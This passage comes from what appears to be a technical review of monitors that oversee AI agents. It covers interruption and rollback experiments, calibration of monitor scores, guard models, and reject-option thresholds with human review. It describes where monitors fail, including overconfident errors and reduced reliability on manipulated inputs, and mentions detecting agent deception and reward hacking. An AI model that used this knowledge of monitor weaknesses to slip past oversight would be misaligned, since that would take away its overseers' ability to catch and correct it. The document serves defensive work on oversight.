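On HotPotQA and GAIA, no version did better than having no monitor, and only one did as well. With rollbacks, MiniMax fell from 64% to about 38% on HotPotQA, while GLM hardly changed. The effects were small on ALFWorld, where the agents usually fail anyway, so there were few successful runs to disrupt. Qwen's 2.8-point gain has a p-value of 0.014, but it is the best result of four versions, and the team treats it as evidence only of the effect's direction, not its size.

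The monitor did so much damage, despite an AUROC of 0.94, partly because it raised far too many alarms. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen alone would have failed 42, but the system interrupted it at least three times on 78. At least 36 of those 78 were therefore questions that Qwen would have answered correctly. Interruption ruined 11 runs in this set and rescued 7. The monitor could rank cases well and still raise alarms on most good runs, because the ranking does not determine how many cases fall above the threshold.

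The number of alarms also helps explain why MiniMax did so badly. Correcting for overconfidence cut GLM's interruptions from 2.5 to 0.7 per task, but MiniMax's only from 2.8 to 2.7. Repeated rollbacks used up MiniMax's 15 actions, and the share of its HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

Interruption ruined only runs in which the agent alone would have succeeded within its first two steps. In one run, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the monitor raised an alarm, so the agent began searching. The search triggered another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

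Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend not interrupting during the first two steps. But waiting too long can eliminate the gain from interrupting. On ALFWorld, when the system interrupted Qwen only late in a run, the success rate was 5.8% with warnings and 4.3% with rollbacks, compared with 5.8% with no monitor. An agent that is usually right at the start should be left alone then, but one that is usually wrong may need help before it has used up its steps.

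The paper's recovery and disruption rates are less reliable than its success rates. An appendix gives MiniMax's disruption rate on the two question-answering benchmarks as 35%, but the fall in its success rate from 64% to 38% would require a disruption rate of about 40% even if interruption had rescued no failing runs.

### How much a better monitor would have helped

The team then looked for a setting that would make interruption worthwhile, mostly using Qwen on HotPotQA, where success without a monitor was 57%. They tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. The best, 0.7, gave 54%, and the worst gave 43%. They also replaced the monitor's judgment with simple rules:

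| When the system interrupted | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57% |
| When the monitor's score exceeded 0.7 | 54% |
| Only after step 5 | 53% |
| When the monitor's score exceeded 0.6 | 51% |
| At random, as often as the monitor | 49% |
| At random, on half of all steps | 42% |

Interrupting at random moments worked almost as well as using the monitor at its usual threshold. The two-point gap means little, because the same setting scored 54.7% in the main experiment and 51% in this one. But the comparison suggests that most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves, and that the monitor's choice of moment made little difference.

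A larger monitor, with 14 billion parameters, did not help either. Its AUROC reached at most 0.93, probably because the training data came from only two benchmarks. More detailed warnings had mixed effects. When the agent's own model wrote a warning tailored to the situation, Qwen's success rate rose from 50% to 54%, still below 57%, while MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%.

Finally, the team calculated how much rollback would help if a perfect predictor interrupted only the runs that would otherwise fail. Success on HotPotQA would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. With no disruptions, the formula reduces to p·r, the failure rate times the share of failures that rollback rescues. Qwen fails 43% of the questions and rollback rescues about 18% of those failures, which gives the 7.7 points. A larger gain for Qwen would require a response that rescues more of the failing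 runs.

Running each task twice without interruption and always keeping the better attempt would have gained more, 11 points for Qwen and MiniMax and 6.7 for GLM. That takes twice the computation and assumes a perfect judge. When a language model chose between two answers, it did no better than chance.

The gain from a second attempt also shows how much these agents vary from run to run. Some of the "recoveries" and "disruptions" in Vasudev and colleagues' comparison would have happened on any rerun. These chance changes cancel out in the overall success rate, but they inflate both r and d. That may be one reason the pilot's rates predicted too large a gain on the full ALFWorld set, where the agent failed more often.

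These experiments are strong evidence against one kind of system, in which a small monitor triggers a blunt response. The standard warning did not tell the agent what was wrong, and a rollback gave it no new information. A much stronger monitor could also explain the problem, a possibility that the calculation for perfect prediction does not cover. All the agents ran in the same software framework. There were also only 30 GAIA tasks, so only changes of about 12 points or more can be distinguished from chance. MiniMax's losses are well beyond that, but GLM's are not.

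### Errors that agents fix themselves

An alarm can correctly identify an error that doesn't need a response. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,259 recorded runs of agents operating websites and desktop programs. Language models marked the errors and three researchers checked each one. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. In one run, an agent booking a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake a step later and reopened the airline's page.

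On tasks that involved operating a computer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 66%. An agent running on GPT-5 corrected 33% of its errors on a separate set of web tasks. Corrections typically took two or three steps, though the slowest took 78.

Suppose a monitor recognized all 1,403 errors and never raised a false alarm. Its precision in detecting errors would be 100%, but 52% of its alarms would be for errors the agent was going to fix anyway. Responding to those alarms would save a few steps at best, and at worst it would derail a run that was about to recover. A more useful measure of precision for deciding when to interrupt is the share of alarms raised on errors that would otherwise persist.

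Duan and colleagues suggest that agents may also learn from fixing an error. After an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 48% of later errors of other types. This is weak evidence of learning, since an agent that can fix one type of error once can probably fix it again even without learning.

The team also built a predictor, ReCoF, which examines up to five recent steps when an error occurs and predicts whether the agent will correct it. Across three agents, ReCoF identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agents never fixed, while asking a language model directly identified 44% to 57%. When ReCoF predicted that an error would persist, it was right about 70% of the time, so roughly three in ten responses based on those predictions would go to an agent that needed no help.

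Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not interrupt any agents, so their study does not show whether acting on ReCoF's predictions would improve results. The errors that agents cannot fix alone may also be the ones that outside help cannot fix. Shi and Assunção found something similar in coding, where monitors mostly flagged problems that were too hard for a retry to solve. A predictor used to decide when to interrupt would have to identify errors that agents can fix only with help.

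Waiting for an agent to correct itself is also safe only while the error can be undone. An agent that deletes a folder of photographs may notice the mistake one step later, when it can no longer recover them.

### Corrections that did help

Specific help has worked better than generic warnings. The monitor in *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses the fault, such as a loop or a claim that the web page does not support, and advises the agent about it. The advice draws on notes from earlier interventions that the system classified as successful. If the agent issues a command that the environment cannot execute, the system prompts it for a valid one instead.

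To measure the effect of the advice, the team took 200 moments at which the monitor had raised an alarm and continued the run from each one twice, once with advice and once without. Ten steps later, the agent had recovered in 121 of the runs with advice and 67 of the runs without it.

| | Recovered with advice | Did not recover with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered without advice | 55 | 12 |
| Did not recover without advice | 66 | 67 |

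These counts give a recovery rate of 66/133, or 50%, and a disruption rate of 12/67, or 18%, so p\* is 27%. Without advice, 67% of the runs did not recover, which is far above that threshold. The ALFWorld pilot's p\* of 82% is not directly comparable, because it covers whole tasks instead of the ten steps after an alarm. But the benefit in this experiment did last to the end of the task, where the advised run had a higher score in 74 of the 200 pairs and the same score in 101. In the other 25 pairs, or one in eight, the advised run scored lower even though the advice was good.

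The check on whether the agent needed help was essential. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent's average reward was 0.170 alone and 0.468 with the full system. When the team removed the check and gave advice at every scheduled point, the reward fell to 0.136, below that of the agent alone.

A case from the same store shows how a fixed rule can go wrong. AgentGuard, an older system, warns an agent when its actions do not seem to change anything. In one task, the warning got the agent out of a search loop. In another, the agent had correctly selected a product's options, but the page looked the same afterward. When the warning appeared, the agent left the page, then bought the product without the options.

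In the main experiments, the same 9-billion-parameter model served as agent, detector and judge of recovery, although human reviewers agreed with its recovery judgments 82% of the time. A 120-billion-parameter model also benefited on the two benchmarks where the team tried it. Part of the improvement came from the requests for valid commands, which carry little risk because replacing a command that cannot run loses little. Without those requests, the WebShop reward was 0.297.

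Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tested a milder response: making an agent look at its surroundings again. In ALFWorld tasks, they sometimes showed the agent an observation that was two steps out of date. They then continued each run with and without a fresh look, using settings that removed random variation so that chance successes would not count as rescues. Among 106 tasks, a fresh look rescued 17 runs and ruined 10 when the observation was outdated, and rescued 2 and ruined 6 when it was correct.

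In a separate set of tasks, a fresh look rescued ten runs. Eight of these also succeeded when the team hid what the look had revealed, so the new information was not always what helped. Taking an extra action may have been enough to change the agent's course.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a policy on such pairs to estimate the chance of success with and without a fresh look, and to act only when the difference justified the risk. In 300 runs on 75 new tasks, the policy rescued 11 runs and ruined 2, raising success from 70.3% to 73.3%. A simpler policy, which looked for signs of a faulty observation and acted about as often, rescued 6 and ruined none. Acting selectively helped, but the one-point difference between the two policies could easily be chance, so the experiment does not establish that predicting the benefit of a response works better than detecting the error.

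*AgentTether* (2026) compares correcting an agent during a run with repairing its work only afterward. Correcting during the run solved 13 more banking tasks but lost 3. It had a net gain of one retail task and no net gain in airline tasks. The comparison covers only tasks that the agent had failed at first, so it does not show how often corrections would ruin a run that was going well.

### What the logs leave out

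Each of these comparisons depends on knowing what the agent would have done without the response. The logs of a deployed system do not contain this, because once the system has rolled back an action, nobody can observe how that run would have continued.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine, using a model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Doctors who trust the model arrange follow-up visits for the patients it flags. The flagged patients who get no visit are then mostly those at lower risk, so precision calculated from their records is too low.

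Intervening on an agent can make the monitor look either less or more accurate than it is. In Ji and colleagues' paired runs, 133 of 200 alarms (67%) were for agents that would not have recovered alone. If the system had given advice after every alarm, only 79 agents would have failed to recover, and the monitor would have seemed right in 40% of cases. A harmful response has the opposite effect. MiniMax failed 36% of the HotPotQA questions alone, but about 62% with rollbacks. A developer who saw only the second figure might think that the monitor was correctly flagging an unreliable agent.

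High recovery rates are just as hard to interpret. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes a monitor at Meta that advises coding agents when they ignore instructions, get stuck in loops or misuse tools. A language model judged that the agent had recovered in 91% of conversations where the monitor intervened once. Some of those agents would have recovered without the advice. An agent that stays stuck is also likely to trigger a second intervention, which removes its conversation from the single-intervention group. Where the monitor intervened several times, the recovery rate was 79%.

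Nanda and colleagues also ran a randomized trial, which avoids both problems. For 15 days, the monitor ran on half of the live traffic. With the monitor, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. Engineers also had to step in 4% less often, and agents used 5% fewer tokens per session. The monitor caused these improvements, but they are averages over all sessions, including those with no alarm, so they are not directly comparable to the 91% recovery rate. They do not show whether the finished code was better.

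In a separate experiment, the team let the monitor examine a random group of runs without sending any advice. It found misbehavior in 18.6% of its checks on those runs, compared with 15.1% in runs that received advice. This design is a random hold-out, in which the software records every alarm but withholds the response from a randomly chosen share of them. The failure rate among the withheld cases gives the monitor's true precision, and comparing it with the failure rate among the other alarms gives the average effect of the response.

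A hold-out cannot separate r from d, because each run is observed either with the response or without it, never both. If the success rate is 50% with the response and 50% without it, the response may have changed nothing, or it may have rescued some runs and disrupted an equal number. Counting rescues and disruptions requires running the same tasks both ways, preferably from a saved copy of the same state. This is practical in a simulation, but not after an agent has done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

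Vasudev and colleagues recommend a paired pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. A pilot of that size can detect a disastrous effect but not a small one. In the set of 100 questions with 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries, the net loss was 4 points, plus or minus about 8.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for the size of a randomized test that checks whether a prediction changes the outcome. Let α₀ and α₁ be the success rates in the two groups and s their sum. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs at least

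N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²)

cases. A fall from 64% to 38%, like MiniMax's, requires 29 cases per group. A rise from 5.8% to 8.6%, like Qwen's on ALFWorld, requires about 650. Even then, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, and raising that to 80% takes roughly twice as many cases.

Withholding responses also deliberately lets some real problems continue. That is acceptable when the response is advice or a retry, but not when the alarm concerns a command that could delete a company's data. Developers can run the paired test for such commands in an isolated copy of the system, where a missed deletion destroys nothing of value.

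## Whether a monitor's confidence can be trusted

A paired test measures the average effect of a response, but a deployed system has to decide each case from the monitor's score alone. If that score were the true probability that something is wrong, the system could act whenever the score exceeded the break-even point, h/(b + h), where h is the harm done by a wrong response and b is the good done by a right one. The break-even point is 10% for a warning that does nine times as much good when right as harm when wrong, and 90% for a suspension that does nine times as much harm when wrong as good when right.

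The calculation fails if a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a real problem. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor that gave every real problem 0.04 and every harmless case 0.03 would have a perfect AUROC, but it would never trigger even the warning. If it gave them 0.99 and 0.97 instead, its AUROC would still be perfect, but it would suspend the harmless cases too.

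### Measuring calibration

A monitor is calibrated if about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 are real problems, and likewise at every other score. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a monitor is from being calibrated. An analyst sorts cases into bins by score and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of real problems. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. The table shows this calculation for 100 hypothetical cases.

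| Average score | Cases | Real problems | Share that are real | Gap | Gap × share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56 | 2 | 3.6% | 0.064 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 18 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.036 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.12. This monitor ranks cases well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its scores are all too high. Suppose a false alarm does four times as much harm as a correct alarm does good, which makes the break-even probability 80%. The system would act on the 24 cases with a score of 0.9. It would gain 18b from the 18 real problems and lose 24b on the six harmless cases, so it would do better without the monitor.

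A low ECE is not enough either. A monitor that gave all 100 cases a score of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero, because 25 of them are real problems, but its scores would not distinguish those 25 from the other 75.

### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the probabilities from neural networks had become less accurate even as the networks made fewer classification errors. It found that the simplest remedy, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. The method has three steps:

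1. Convert the score to odds and take the logarithm. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2.
2. Divide by a number T, the temperature. With T = 2, the result is 1.1.
3. Convert back to a probability, which gives 0.75.

A temperature above 1 pulls scores toward 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them toward 0 or 1. The developer picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on labeled cases kept out of training. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the monitor gave to the correct label.

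*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident. The temperatures that best corrected their scores ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9.0, a score of 99.9% becomes 68%. Fitting this one parameter cut the models' expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the cases, and it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested it on detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text for a model to read). Scaling roughly halved the detectors' expected calibration error (ECE) but removed no false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. It changes which cases are flagged only at other thresholds. With a temperature of 2, a case needs an original score of about 0.988 to pass a threshold of 0.9, but only 0.012 to pass a threshold of 0.1.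 Correcting an overconfident monitor therefore triggers fewer of the drastic responses set at high thresholds and more of the mild ones set at low thresholds.

Pulling scores toward 0.5 cannot repair the monitor in the table, because it would lower the 0.9 but raise the 0.1, which is already too high. That monitor needs all its scores lowered. Platt scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as the more general method, can do this because it also adds a constant to the logarithm of the odds.

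### Correcting for a different base rate

The table's scores would be right for another base rate. Suppose the developer trained the monitor on equal numbers of real problems and harmless cases, then used it where only a quarter of cases are real problems. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

correct odds = original odds × (odds of a problem in use) / (odds of a problem in training).

The odds were 1 to 1 in training and are 1 to 3 in use, so correcting a score means dividing its odds by three. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 3, or a probability of 75%. A score of 0.5 becomes 25%, and 0.1 becomes 3.6%. These match the shares in the table.

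The correction grows quickly as problems become rarer. The next table applies it to the same monitor.

| Base rate in use | What a score of 0.9 really means | Score needed for a true 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 4 | 75% | 0.964 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 0.9989 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.9999 |

If 1 in 100 agents is harmful, a developer who suspends agents at a score of 0.9 may be suspending mostly harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9989 would fix this in theory, but the monitor would have to reliably distinguish between scores of 0.998 and 0.999.

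The formula also assumes that only the mix of cases has changed. If the harmless cases the monitor sees in use look more suspicious than those in training, the correction will be too small. And the developer has to know the base rate, which for rare problems means checking many cases by hand.

### A model trained for calibration

Some developers try to train models to be calibrated. Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe opened to early users in September 2026, answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of words. TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the evidence on such models, the company has not published the training data, the reward or any results on public benchmarks.

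In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev as a monitor on 7,193 cases from 44 benchmarks, using the outputs of five small language models. The cases covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, compliance with harmful requests and exploiting flaws in a grading scheme. For each case, they asked Jev a standard question about whether the output showed the failure. On the 31 benchmarks that suited a yes-or-no version of this question and had enough cases with and without the failure, Jev's median AUROC was 0.886. Jev was given no labeled examples, yet on 25 of the 31 it did better than simple classifiers, including one trained on the benchmark's own labels.

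The probabilities were much less accurate than the ranking. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.168. Some of that is noise, because the share of real problems in a small bin varies by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor would have had an ECE of about 0.074 on the same number of cases. But on 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the ECE was higher than chance could plausibly explain.

Jev's probabilities were miscalibrated mainly because their average did not match the true share of failures, typically missing it by 12.5 percentage points. On the social bias tests, Jev gave an average probability of 35% when about 90% of the cases counted as failures. Faulty labels could account for some of these errors, since many labels came from automatic graders. But the expected calibration error (ECE) also exceeded chance on six of the eight benchmarks whose labels followed from a known right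 answer or came from a grader that agreed with people.

When Guo and colleagues pooled all the cases, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.047, because overestimates on some benchmarks offset underestimates on others. A developer who uses Jev for one kind of task will get that task's error, not the pooled one. A vendor's overall calibration figure can therefore be correct but a poor guide to setting a threshold.

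It is also unclear whether this type of training improves calibration. *UniJev* (2026) compared five published methods of training for calibrated decisions with ordinary training on labeled examples. One of the five methods reduced ECE on images and video, but the other four increased it because the models became more confident without becoming much more accurate. TypeSafe's own method is secret, so this is only indirect evidence about Jev.

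### Ten labeled cases

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to move the threshold without changing the probabilities. They labeled ten random cases from a benchmark, found the threshold that worked best on those ten, and applied it to the rest. They judged thresholds by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if both precision and the hit rate are high. With a threshold of 0.5, the median F1 was 0.706. Choosing the threshold from ten cases raised it to 0.793, and the best possible threshold for each benchmark would have given 0.849.

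Most of the gain came from four benchmarks on which Jev ranked cases very well but rarely scored them above 0.5. On the eight benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, a threshold of 0.5 already worked well, and fitting a new one to ten cases lowered F1 by 0.025. So the method helps when the scores are far off but slightly hurts otherwise, and a developer with only ten labels may not know which situation applies.

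Guo and colleagues also tried to correct the base rate without any labels. The method starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects every probability by Bayes' rule, uses the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats. It lowered the median F1 to between 0.571 and 0.690, depending on the first guess.

One limit of the ten-label remedy, for a monitor that triggers responses that do harm when it is wrong, is that F1 doesn't depend on the good a correct alarm does (b) or the harm a false alarm does (h). For a perfectly calibrated monitor with Jev's best F1, the threshold that maximizes F1 would be about 0.42. That is the break-even point only if h is about 0.7 times b. A developer can instead choose the threshold that gives the highest V on the labeled cases.

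Fitting a threshold is harder when problems are rare. Failures made up about 40% of cases on the typical benchmark, so ten random cases usually included several. If only 1 in 100 cases had a real problem, ten random cases would include none 90% of the time, leaving no failures to fit the threshold to.

### Wrong with more than 90% confidence

Jev's confidence was generally informative. The half of its verdicts furthest from 0.5 were right 93% of the time, compared with 79% for all verdicts, so withholding the doubtful ones is attractive. But on social bias, the most confident tenth of its verdicts were all wrong, apparently because the standard question described something different from what the labels recorded.

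Confident errors do the most damage when the response is drastic. A developer can raise the threshold to keep low-confidence errors from triggering a suspension, but a confident error passes any threshold that still lets real alarms through. Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide the problem because it averages over all cases. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on 950 of 1,000 cases and gives the other 50 a score of 0.95, although only 30 of them are real problems. Its ECE is under 0.02, which looks excellent. But if a wrong response does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, acting on those 50 alarms does six times as much harm as good.

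In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured such errors directly in guard models, which are monitors that classify requests to a chatbot, or its replies, as safe or unsafe. They defined the overconfident error rate as the share of all cases that a guard judges wrongly with more than 90% confidence. Among the guards that classified best, their own LLaDA-Guard had a low rate, while Qwen3Guard had a substantially higher one, even though it was the best at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones.

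Lek and colleagues give these rates only as a plot, but their log loss scores show the same weakness, because log loss penalizes confident errors most. An error made with 60% confidence adds 0.9 to the total, and one made with 99.9% confidence adds 6.9. The table gives averages over seven sets of test cases.

| Guard model | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.47 |
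| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.35 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.48 |

A developer who compared NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 by ECE alone would see almost no difference, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high. Llama Guard 4 would have had a lower log loss, 0.69, if it had given every case a probability of 50%.

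Unlike the other guards, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and tests whether they are easier to restore if the text is assumed to be safe or unsafe. Its verdict therefore depends on the whole text and less on a single alarming phrase. This takes six passes over the text by default, while an ordinary guard typically needs one. LLaDA-Guard was also less well calibrated than Llama Guard 3 on harmless prompts that look dangerous, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on these prompts was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for Llama Guard 3.

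The overconfident error rate combines confident misses with confident false alarms, which makes it less useful for deciding when to act. Of the two, only false alarms trigger a response, so a developer should count them separately and compare them with correct alarms at the same confidence. In a test with 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, WildGuard raised only five false alarms, but one had a confidence of 99.4%.

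Manipulated inputs can make the most confident verdicts the least reliable. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four decision models in *Too Fast to Doubt?* and found that the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.6% on clean inputs to more than 36% on manipulated ones.

### Building the costs into training

When one error does far more harm than the other, developers often train the monitor to avoid it by making it count for more in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that this can backfire.

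These economists, from MIT and three other universities, trained neural networks to find diseases in chest X-rays. In one experiment, they treated missing a case of pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They trained one network with this ratio built in. They trained another without it, then applied the ratio to its finished predictions by multiplying the odds of pneumonia by 99. They judged both by the weighted loss, which the first network was trained to reduce. The second network still did better in all five runs, with an average loss of 0.749 against 0.805.

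In their explanation, the network must learn both to tell X-rays apart and to turn what it has learned into a prediction that reflects the costs. The weights are right for the second task but interfere with the first. With a 99-to-1 weight, the best output for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia is 92%, and for one with a 50% chance it is 99%. These outputs are so close that learning to distinguish the two X-rays barely reduces the loss. Since training changes the network only as far as doing so reduces the loss, the network learns less.

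Weighted training also miscalibrates the network by design, so an output of 50% should mean a 1% chance of pneumonia. Anyone who knows the weights can correct this by dividing the odds by 99, but that does not recover distinctions the network never learned. Prompting a monitor to err toward blocking, as Anthropic does in the first stage of its monitor, similarly mixes the harm of each kind of error into the verdict, although Autor and colleagues did not test prompts.

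Training a monitor without weighting errors by how harmful they are has a practical advantage too. One calibrated monitor can serve several responses, with a threshold of 10% for a warning and 90% for a suspension, and a developer who revises the estimate of h only has to move a threshold. But the developer still has to account for the harm at some stage. When Autor and colleagues left the neutral network's predictions unadjusted, those predictions did significantly worse than the weighted network's.

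The evidence comes from two kinds of image classification. The quality of the final yes-or-no decisions improved by about 6% for pneumonia, but did not improve for two of the other three lung and heart conditions. The experiments put the extra weight on misses, but a developer worried about wrong detections would put it on false alarms. The theory covers both choices and allows for exceptions. Weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn when the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so it might help where the first distinctions are easy. A monitor for rare problems gives most of its cases a probability near zero, and nobody has yet shown which effect is stronger there.

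## Letting the monitor withhold a verdict

A developer who uses Jev could keep the more confident half of its verdicts, which were right more often, and have it abstain on the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, and credit its basic rule to Chow, who published it in 1970.

In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state Chow's rule in terms of expected losses. The monitor calculates the expected loss from each possible verdict and gives the verdict with the smallest, unless that loss exceeds the loss from withholding. If every wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and every withheld one has a loss of 0.1, the monitor should give a verdict only when the probability that it is correct is at least 90%.

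### Coverage and selective risk

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) use two numbers to describe a classifier that can abstain. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict. Selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which equals the error rate if every error counts as 1.

In the 100 hypothetical cases from the discussion of calibration, the monitor's corrected probabilities give 56 cases a 3.6% chance of a real problem, 20 cases 25%, and 24 cases 75%. If the monitor must judge every case, it raises an alarm on the last 24 and makes 13 errors, so its risk is 13% at full coverage. If it judges only the 56 cases on which it is at least 90% sure, it makes 2 errors. Coverage drops to 56% and selective risk to 3.6%.

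A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off for every possible cutoff. An analyst ranks the verdicts from most to least confident and plots the error rate among the top k as k grows. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of those error rates:

AURC = (1/n) × [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(n)],

where R(k) is the error rate among the k most confident verdicts. A lower area is better. An error near the top of the ranking counts for far more than one near the bottom, because it stays in the average at almost every coverage. With 100 verdicts, an error in first place adds about 0.052 to the area and an error in last place adds 0.0001.

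Franc and colleagues point out that the area is the selective risk a developer would get on average by picking the coverage at random. Developers don't pick it at random, so a developer who knows what coverage they need should look at the risk at that coverage instead. They may also start from a maximum risk or from Chow's penalty for withholding. Franc and colleagues proved that in every case the best policy is to withhold a verdict when its expected loss exceeds a threshold, and that only the threshold differs between cases.

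El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how many verdicts a classifier must withhold to avoid all errors. They assumed that some rule in a known set labels every case correctly. Under that assumption, a classifier is never wrong if it gives a verdict only when all the rules consistent with its training data agree. If the set of rules is finite, the share of withheld cases shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. For some larger sets, such as the set of all linear rules, the classifier may have to withhold every verdict.

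### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A monitor of coding agents can't count on having a rule that is always right. If it reads only messages and commands, it receives the same input whether or not a folder contains a junction (a link to another folder) that leads to the user's photographs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls abstaining on such cases ambiguity rejection, and distinguishes it from novelty rejection, which means abstaining because a case is too different from the training data.

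A folder listing will settle the junction case, but more training examples will not. The monitor does need more examples when a tool is unfamiliar. The two problems also need different detectors. A probability near 0.5 can reveal an ambiguous case, but models often give wrong answers with high probability on unfamiliar ones. Hendrickx and colleagues describe novelty detectors that typically work as a separate filter, comparing each case with the training data before the classifier runs.

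Letting a monitor abstain may not help if its confidence score measures the wrong kind of doubt. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy: verdicts in any band of confidence must be right no more often than those above it. Doku tested this on predictions of film ratings, using the number of past observations as the measure of confidence. This measure worked well when the doubt came from having little data. When viewers' tastes had changed over time, accuracy fell at three steps as the threshold rose, the same number as when the system abstained at random. Measures based on recent data or on disagreement between models reduced this to one or two steps. A monitor trained on many examples of last year's agents could have the same problem.

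### Doing nothing or asking for a review

The effect of abstaining depends on how the system responds. If it does nothing, abstaining is equivalent to raising no alarm, so letting the monitor abstain amounts to raising the alarm threshold. The break-even rule already covers the choice of threshold.

Abstaining adds something new if it triggers a review. Let p be the probability that something is wrong, b the good done by acting on a real problem, h the harm done by acting on a harmless case, and c the cost of a review. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. Compared with handling every case perfectly at no cost, the expected losses are:

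- pb for doing nothing, because a real problem goes untreated
- (1 − p)h for acting, because the case may be harmless
- c for a review.

Chow's rule picks the option with the smallest expected loss. A review is better than doing nothing if c < pb, which means p > c/b. It is better than acting if c < (1 − p)h, which means p < 1 − c/h. The system should therefore do nothing when p is below c/b, ask for a review when p is between c/b and 1 − c/h, and act when p is above 1 − c/h.

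With b = 10, h = 20 and c = 1, the limits are 0.10 and 0.95. Without reviews, the single threshold would be h/(b + h) = 0.67. The table shows expected losses at several probabilities.

| Probability of a real problem | Do nothing | Act | Review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 19 | 1 | Do nothing |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 15 | 1 | Review |
| 0.67 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 1 | Review |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2 | 1 | Review |
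| 0.97 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 1 | Act |

Reviews are most valuable at the old threshold, where doing nothing and acting are equally bad. Once c reaches bh/(b + h), which is 6.7 in this example, reviews are not worthwhile at any probability.

In the batch of 100 cases, a system without reviews would act on the 24 cases with a 75% chance of a real problem. It would gain 180 from the 18 real problems and lose 120 on the six harmless cases, for a net gain of 60. A system with reviews would send 44 cases to the reviewer and would not act on any alarm without a review. It would gain 230 from the 23 real problems among those cases and lose 44 on the reviews, for a net gain of 186. Reviewing 44 cases is a heavy load, and a reviewer who makes mistakes would reduce the gain.

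A slow review can also do harm. If the agent waits, the delay to harmless work is part of c. If the agent keeps working, a real problem does further damage d before the reviewer responds, and the expected loss from a review rises to c + pd. The limits become c/(b − d) and (h − c)/(h + d). With d = 5 they are 0.20 and 0.76, so the system should act sooner on strong alarms and ask for fewer reviews of weak ones.

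All of these limits depend on calibrated probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and that separate thresholds for each class did better on remote-sensing images. For a monitor, this would mean using labeled cases to set separate thresholds for when to withhold a verdict of misbehavior and when to withhold a verdict of no misbehavior.

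### A low selective risk without a single alarm

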